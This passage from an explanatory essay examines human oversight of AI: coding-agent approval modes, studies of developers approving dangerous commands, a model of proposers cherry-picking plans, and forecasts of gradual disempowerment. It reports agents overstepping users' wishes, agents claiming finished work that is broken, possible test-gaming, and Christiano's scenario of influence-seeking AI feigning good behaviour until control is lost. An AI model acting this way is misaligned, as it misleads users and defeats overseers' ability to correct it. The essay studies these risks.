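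Checking is still worthwhile here under the earlier inequality, even when decisions must be very fast, because acting on a false alarm could kill millions of people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to respond. He judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, which gave him a reason to doubt the warning that didn't come from the system itself. He correctly reported a malfunction, which investigators later blamed on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

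A country can give itself more time by making it safer to wait. If an attack would destroy all of its missiles, its leader has to use them at once or lose them. If some are on submarines that the enemy can't find, she can wait to see whether the warning is true and still retaliate. The submarines improve what happens if she refuses to launch, which is the same protection that a decent reversion budget gave voters in Oregon. The United States and Russia both have such submarines, so their ten-minute deadline comes partly from their own plans to be able to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroys them.

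In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the United States and China had jointly said so. The promise is easier to believe than one that only helps the other side, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war by mistake. But the statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. It also doesn't say how much time or what independent information the human should have, so it would allow a president to decide in four minutes after reading a single AI-written assessment.

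## Coding agents: approving work that nobody has time to read

Many software developers approve proposals from AI systems all day. A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes code and also acts on a developer's computer, for example by running commands or deleting files. Developers adopted these agents earlier than most other workers, so there is unusually good data on what they approve, what they refuse and when.

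### From single actions to standing permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before changing any file or running any shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but concedes that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. A developer quoted in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

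Approving a plan takes fewer clicks than approving each step. The agent describes what it intends to do and, if the developer accepts, carries out the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which used an AI classifier to analyse about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

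With standing permission, the agent doesn't ask, and the developer interrupts if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used Claude Code about 750 times did so in over 40%.

Anthropic also lets another AI system take over approval. This was optional until August 2026, when it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a classifier checks each action in place of the user, unless the user or an employer has chosen otherwise. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI offers a similar mode for its coding agent, Codex.

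| Arrangement | When the developer can refuse | Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before it happens | Users approve 97% of requests |
| Approve a plan | Before the work starts | Users reject 39% of plans |
| Standing permission | During the work or afterwards | Experienced users interrupt about 9% of turns |
| Approval by a classifier | During the work or afterwards, or when the classifier gives up | In one test, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands |

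### Are people reading the requests?

Most requests are for harmless steps such as running a test, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. An approval rate of 97% therefore doesn't prove that users have stopped paying attention.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people would notice a bad request. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

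The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers protecting a real project would probably do better. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic was using the results to argue for its own classifier, which had performed less well on harder cases. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped what its user wanted. The company said relying on the classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action. Still, even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss most of them.

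Developers' own accounts also suggest that many don't look closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and tire of more requests.

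Approval requests can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request hadn't made the consequences clear. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

Writing rules in advance may not help much. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving approval to an AI model.

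Users reject plans about 13 times as often as single actions. A plan is easier to understand than a shell command, and rejecting one early wastes little work. The developer can also tell the agent what to change, which gives her more power than an Oregon voter facing a finished budget. Approving plans therefore seems a better use of limited attention than approving every step, though the agent may still carry out a good plan unsafely.

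### Refusing during the work, or after it

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they go from interrupting it in 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching for trouble, while The Decoder considers it small.

Longer turns could account for much of the rise in interruptions per turn. In Anthropic's later study, each message from a novice led to about five actions, and each message from an expert led to about 12. If new and experienced users differ by as much, new users interrupt about once per 100 actions and experienced users about once per 133. This is only a rough check, because the later study rated people's expertise at the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

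In *SWE-chat*, an independent study, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Across all the agents in the data, only 59% of agent-written code ended up in a *commit*, a saved set of changes. Developers still refuse agents' work, but much of that refusal now happens after the agent has acted.

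Late refusal works fairly well for code because a developer can undo a bad edit, but it doesn't help if the agent has already published a password. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

Developers interrupt agents mainly to correct their course rather than to prevent risky actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they interrupted because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Developers also have little time to step in. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and agents take about ten actions per message on average, so a person watching the screen faces much the same problem as the traders in the flash crash.

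Some developers don't watch their coding agents work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks in when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, he goes back to reviewing it himself. This is a sensible way to divide his attention, since his colleagues never agreed to the risk.

An agent can also stop and ask for guidance. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, and reported that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The two studies cover different users and periods, but a developer shouldn't count on the agent to notice when it needs her guidance.

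### More code than reviewers can read

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much developers' output rose after they adopted AI tools. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with each adopter matched to a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

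| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If the extra code is spread evenly across pull requests, each one is about seven times as long as before.

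Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. If the two initially matter equally, the relationship at each stage is

**output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).**

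If code and human effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26.

The study measured output at each stage but not review time, so slow review may not be the whole explanation. Agents may save their work in smaller pieces, which would inflate the number of commits, and developers may abandon more projects that were never worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in some of the largest app stores but no increase in total use, possibly because many of the new apps weren't very good.

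Slow review at least keeps some bad code from reaching users, but reviewers can clear a backlog by reading less. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and others, which found that projects accepted pull requests written partly by AI faster than those written by people alone, and with fewer reviews and comments. Some of the AI-assisted changes may have been easier to check.

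Baumann and colleagues report that the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in those commits, compared with 0.12 in commits written entirely by people. Reviewers now have less time to read agents' code, but this result is a good reason to read it more closely, even though the projects may have differed in other ways.

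### Why did the proposer choose this plan?

An approver who can't judge a plan can still learn something from the fact that the proposer chose it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which the proposer privately knows of K workable plans and puts forward one. Each plan is worth some amount x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, and refusal is worth 0 to both. The values of x follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so large values are rarer than small ones.

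The two sides mostly want the same things. A plan picked at random would be worth 1 on average to each of them, and 86% of plans would benefit both. But if the approver can never evaluate the plan, the proposer offers the one with the highest x. The expected value of that x is

**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.**

By approving blindly, the approver can therefore expect 2 minus this sum.

| Plans the proposer can choose from | Expected x | What she expects from blind approval | Her choice if refusal is worth 0 | Her choice if refusal is worth −0.5 |
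|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Approve | Approve |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.17 | Approve | Approve |
| 4 | 2.08 | −0.08 | Refuse | Approve |
| 6 | 2.45 | −0.45 | Refuse | Approve |
| 7 | 2.59 | −0.59 | Refuse | Refuse |

When refusal is worth 0, a reviewer does better by approving blindly than by refusing only if the proposer has three plans or fewer. With four, she should refuse, even though most of the plans would have been good for her.

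AI makes this problem worse if it lets a proposer generate more plans. In another version of the example, where the proposer searches for plans over time, finding them twice as fast can cut the proposer's payoff by 44% and the approver's by 35%. A faster proposer can wait for a plan that suits it better, so the approver trusts it less and refuses more often.

The last column of the table is an extension that isn't in the paper. Suppose the approver has come to depend on the proposer, so refusing now gives her a payoff of −0.5. She will approve blindly as long as she expects at least that much from approving, which is true up to K = 6. With six plans, she approves and expects −0.45. Before she became dependent, she would have refused and got 0.

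She isn't making a mistake, because −0.45 is better than −0.5. But dependence has removed the distrust that protected her, though anyone who saw only her decisions might think she had come to trust the proposer. If her payoff from refusing were −1, she would approve blindly with as many as ten plans, and with ten her expected payoff would be −0.93. A software team is in this position if it can't understand an agent's code and could no longer write its own. Developers who merely prefer to work with AI are better off, because they can still work without it if a plan looks suspicious enough.

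### How much checking is enough?

In the main version of the model, the approver can sometimes evaluate the plan, but the proposer doesn't know when. Suppose she can evaluate it a quarter of the time and the proposer has eight plans. The proposer can offer its favourite, which she will reject if she can see that it harms her, or its favourite among the plans that benefit them both.

If she approves every plan she can't evaluate, the proposer will offer its favourite plan whenever that is worth over a third more to it than the safer one. Her occasional checks therefore deter it only when it has little to gain. For example, it will offer a plan worth 3 instead of one worth 1.8, because a 75% chance of having the first plan approved is worth 2.25.

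Ali and colleagues show that the reviewer approves only about 17% of the plans she can't evaluate. The proposer then risks proposing its favourite plan only if that plan is worth about three times as much as the safer one, and 84% of its proposals benefit both sides. But the reviewer approves only 34% of proposals overall, so she turns down many good ones.

Occasional informed review therefore restrains a proposer much more when the approver is also willing to refuse plans she can't check. Developers who approve 97% of requests get little of this extra protection. Using the example's figures, an approver would need to be able to evaluate about two-thirds of the plans to safely accept the rest blindly.

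Below that threshold, more review lets more good plans through but doesn't improve the proposer's behavior. Both sides benefit when good plans go through, so the proposer has a reason to make its plans easier to check. Dependence can also remove that reason. When there are six plans and refusing lowers her payoff by 0.5, the approver already says yes to anything she can't evaluate, so helping her understand the plans would only help her catch the bad ones.

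Another remedy is to make the proposer offer a choice of plans. If the approver can't evaluate either of two plans and picks one at random, approving blindly beats refusing up to K = 6 instead of K = 3, even when refusal is worth 0. Coding agents already do something similar. Anthropic found that 35% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it was to offer a choice between approaches. But a short menu can backfire when the proposer has many plans to choose from, because the proposer can include one good option for approvers who can tell the difference and fill the rest with plans that suit itself. When the number of plans is large, the menu has to contain about 37% of them to win over an approver who can't evaluate any, so an agent that could write 100 versions of a program would have to show about 37.

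The model applies only when the proposer's aims differ from the approver's, but an agent can create the same problem without being selfish. If its training rewarded code that passes tests, it might choose the version most likely to pass, even if another would be easier to maintain. It might also make unfinished work look complete. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. This shows that agents' reports can be unreliable, but it doesn't show that the agents or their suppliers were trying to gain anything.

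Code review, like a council's threat to reject a budget, restrains only proposers who have something to lose. An agent may have nothing to lose unless its training takes rejections into account. But when a developer submits an agent's code to someone else's project, she is the proposer, and she could lose the maintainers' trust. Maintainers may therefore get better submissions by reading some randomly chosen pull requests in full, but only if they are also prepared to reject code they don't understand.

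## The forecast that whole societies will be unable to refuse

A maintainer who rejects code she doesn't understand may delay one project. Some researchers expect whole countries to face a similar choice with much worse consequences. Citizens and governments would keep the legal right to stop relying on AI, but stopping would cause more harm than they could bear.

### Machines that outrun criticism

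The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this forecast in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that human criticism of a machine may arrive long after it is of any use, contrary to the common assumption that people can always step in and stop a machine because they built it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner could stop production on any day, but unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

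Wiener had modest evidence, including a program that could beat its own programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of training. The flash crash later showed the same problem on a much larger scale, and CME's five-second pause helped only because the exchange had built it in beforehand. Nobody has built a similar pause for a whole economy. An approver who can't refuse in time depends entirely on the proposer's aims. Wiener advised being "quite sure" of a machine's purpose before starting it if people won't be able to interrupt it.

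In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a slower failure. He expects AI to be best at goals that people can easily measure, such as reducing reported crime, and worse at what they really want, such as preventing crime. People correct the measures until the system becomes too complex for them to follow. Some states may try to slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they really are getting richer.

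In the second part of Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while good behaviour earns them more influence. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave. Generals might give an order and find that nothing happens. In this scenario, the AI system proposing plans has its own aims. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but said he didn't know how often.

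On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI on a vast scale. One was that "you don't have any other options", which is a bad reversion outcome. The other was that the system "could clearly stop you". The setter model doesn't cover the second case, because it assumes that a refusal takes effect.

### Institutions that no longer need people

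*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of the forecast, which doesn't require any AI system to seek power. It starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need workers and customers. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people more than elections do.

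They support this with the example of "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and can give their citizens less attention as a result. This is reasonable evidence, but such states don't all develop the same way. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could eventually do nearly all intellectual work, including the jobs that displaced workers would move to. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would then have less reason to fear a strike or a tax revolt. The government is the proposer in this case, and the public would lose influence over it. Its aims could drift away from the public's, and the public could no longer hurt it by refusing to cooperate.

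Competition then puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a cautious country may fall behind a reckless one. This step makes the reversion outcome worse, because refusing AI hurts a company or country more once its rivals have adopted it. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, even before it can. The evidence on whether AI users are already losing skills is mixed.

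Each of these choices can be sensible for whoever makes it. A company saves money, a ministry answers letters faster and a student picks a more promising career. But together the choices are hard to reverse, and fixing one problem can cause another. If people lose their wages and the government supports them instead, for example, the government gains new power over them. Both mechanisms then apply, because people have a worse fallback and less influence over the government they depend on.

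The setter model shows why the combination matters. The table below uses the earlier scale. The public is the approver, with its ideal at 50, and an institution such as a government is the proposer.

| | Public's fallback is 40 | Public's fallback is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution's favourite plan is 55 | Accepts 55 and loses 25 | Accepts 55 and loses 25 |
| Institution's favourite plan is 100 | Accepts 60 and loses 100 | Accepts 100 and loses 2,500 |

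Dependence alone causes the public no extra loss here, and a change in the institution's aims causes a fairly small loss while the fallback holds. Together, they multiply that original loss by 100. A critic could therefore refute most of the forecast by showing that one of them won't happen.

### Replies to the forecast

Societies depend on electricity and markets and could hardly give them up, yet most people don't feel exploited by either. This is good evidence that dependence alone doesn't cause exploitation. But power companies need workers and paying customers, and they answer to governments that need voters, which puts them in the top right-hand corner of the table. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove this need for people, so the comparison with electricity doesn't show that societies could depend on AI without being exploited.

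The strongest reply to this forecast comes from Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI and argues that aligned AI would help people keep control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), he points out that leaders with truthful AI advisers would hear about a coming loss of power in time to prevent it. People who owned shares would still receive income after wages disappeared, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. He guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

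In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit asked whom the AI would be aligned to. If a government's AI systems served the state as an institution, officials might end up just approving whatever those systems produced. If they served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. He also doubted that formal ownership brings control, since Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has little say over them. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than by quiet drift, since Parliament fought Charles I and had him executed.

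Davidson's reply works well against the claim that everybody will lose control, but less well against the claim that most people will. He accepts that a small group of owners and officials might keep their power while everyone else loses theirs. Citizens who couldn't refuse those few dozen people would be little better off than if they couldn't refuse a system with nobody in charge.

Competition among AI suppliers could protect customers against hold-up, but it doesn't protect them against the pressure to use AI at all, and more suppliers may increase that pressure. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of firms adapting their models. Some sold truthful AI, but most customers preferred AI that flattered them. He also thinks a few companies could agree on limits more easily than many could.

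AI may improve fallbacks as well as weaken them, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates to represent people's interests. Davidson suggests that governments tax AI to give everyone an investment from which they can spend only the income. Like Oregon's safety net, this would guarantee people something even if later negotiations went badly. Kulveit objects that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Davidson fairly answers that this is already true, though today's states also need their citizens' work. A greater weakness of AI fallbacks is that a second model doesn't help when all the models share the same fault.

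Davidson also expects people to have time to respond, since the problem would develop gradually and AI could help them understand it. Christiano worries that if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one that prompts serious reform. The problem may also develop less gradually than Davidson expects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, writes that superintelligent AI researchers could arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not.

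Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of gradual disempowerment include the forces that reinforce it but omit resistance. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through. A Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Such opposition makes a smooth slide into dependence less likely. But someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may still rely on AI at work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to suppress.

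Matthew Barnett disputes whether the outcome would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he notes that economic growth cost the aristocracy much of its power and that people don't generally regret it. But the aristocracy lost that power to other people. The comparison is reassuring only if whoever gains power from AI uses it well, which is the point in dispute.

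### The argument of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined a public argument about handing decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power.

| Who | Position | Evidence |
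|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees | People will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI | Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, in February | "We really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases | Newspaper interview |
| Dario Amodei, in November | AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" | His own post |
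| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Society should not accept a "handover" to AI | His own post |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A gradual handover is a "terrible idea" | Remarks at a conference |

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". His denial is compatible with much of the Axios report, because the unnamed sources described some employees' views about authority, while Amodei spoke for himself about free will. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks, including one that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions than AI. Axios stood by its report.

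Amodei opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei has a point, since his rivals also sell systems that automate more and more work.

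But his distinction offers limited protection against gradual disempowerment, which could happen without anyone handing over government. Ministers might ask AI which law to pass, then have it write the law and explain what it means, and each of those is a task. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science.

In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticises what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over from people as the driving force in society. He gives his own view, not OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a lecture that people in the industry agree on this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.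 This belief could help bring the outcome about. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers ruin a sound bank because they expect it to fail. Similarly, a company that expects all its rivals to hand decisions to AI has little reason to hold back.

### Refusing alone and refusing together

Suppose ten companies use AI. Giving it up costs a company 5 in lost efficiency, plus 4 in lost customers for each rival that keeps using it:

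**loss from refusing = 5 + 4 × number of rivals that carry on.**

A company that refuses alone loses 41, but if all ten refuse, each loses only 5 because no customers move. By the earlier square-root formula, a company acting alone will tolerate a departure of up to 6.4 from its ideal to keep its AI, while ten acting together will tolerate only up to 2.2. Together, they could therefore reject departures between 2.2 and 6.4 that each would have to accept alone.

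The hard part is holding the group together, as with a joint pause by AI companies. If nine companies refuse and the tenth carries on, the tenth takes 4 from each of the others, 36 in total. Cheating is hardest to punish between countries. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the strongest economies may become those where people have the least influence.

Davidson is more hopeful because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly. Each can therefore punish a broken promise by breaking its own. But in arguing against his own view, he says that countries couldn't verify one another's promises without inspecting training data and code, which none of them would allow. AI companies' pledges since 2023 don't suggest that competitors find restraint easy.

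Joint refusal also does little harm only when AI's main benefit is an advantage over rivals. Two armies that both give up a faster targeting system may lose little, but if every drug company gave up AI that could find a cancer treatment, patients would go without the treatment.

The longer the companies wait to refuse together, the more they lose by doing so. If the ten companies let go of everyone who can work without AI, the efficiency loss from refusing might grow from 5 to 60. Each would then lose 60 even if they all refused together. A perfect agreement could still keep them from losing customers to one another, but they would lack the staff who can work without AI.

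### What to watch for

Christiano may be right that there will be no obvious moment of failure, so it would help to choose the warning signs in advance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the decisions and spending that companies leave to AI, and how complex laws become. The table adds some signs that follow from the setter model.

| What to measure | Would support the forecast | Would weaken it |
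|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A large, lasting fall | A share close to its long-run level |
| Governments that rely less on taxing wages | They become less responsive to voters | Voters keep their influence |
| Major company decisions | AI makes more of them without human review | People review them and sometimes reverse them |
| Planned trials without AI | Essential services stop | Services continue, even if more slowly |
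| Joint limits on AI | Members leave when a rival gains an advantage | The limits hold even when they are costly |

No single sign would be enough to confirm the forecast. Labour's share of income could fall while people grew richer and kept their political power, as Davidson expects at least some owners of capital to do. A better test would compare places where AI replaces wages as a source of tax revenue at different times. If governments became less responsive soon after the change, and similar governments where it had not yet happened didn't, that would be good evidence for the part of the forecast about institutions needing people.

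Trials without AI would test the other part. The Pentagon's removal of Claude and the June suspension were weak tests because most users moved to another AI model. A country could learn more by running a tax office or a hospital's scheduling without any AI for a week and recording which work its staff could no longer do.
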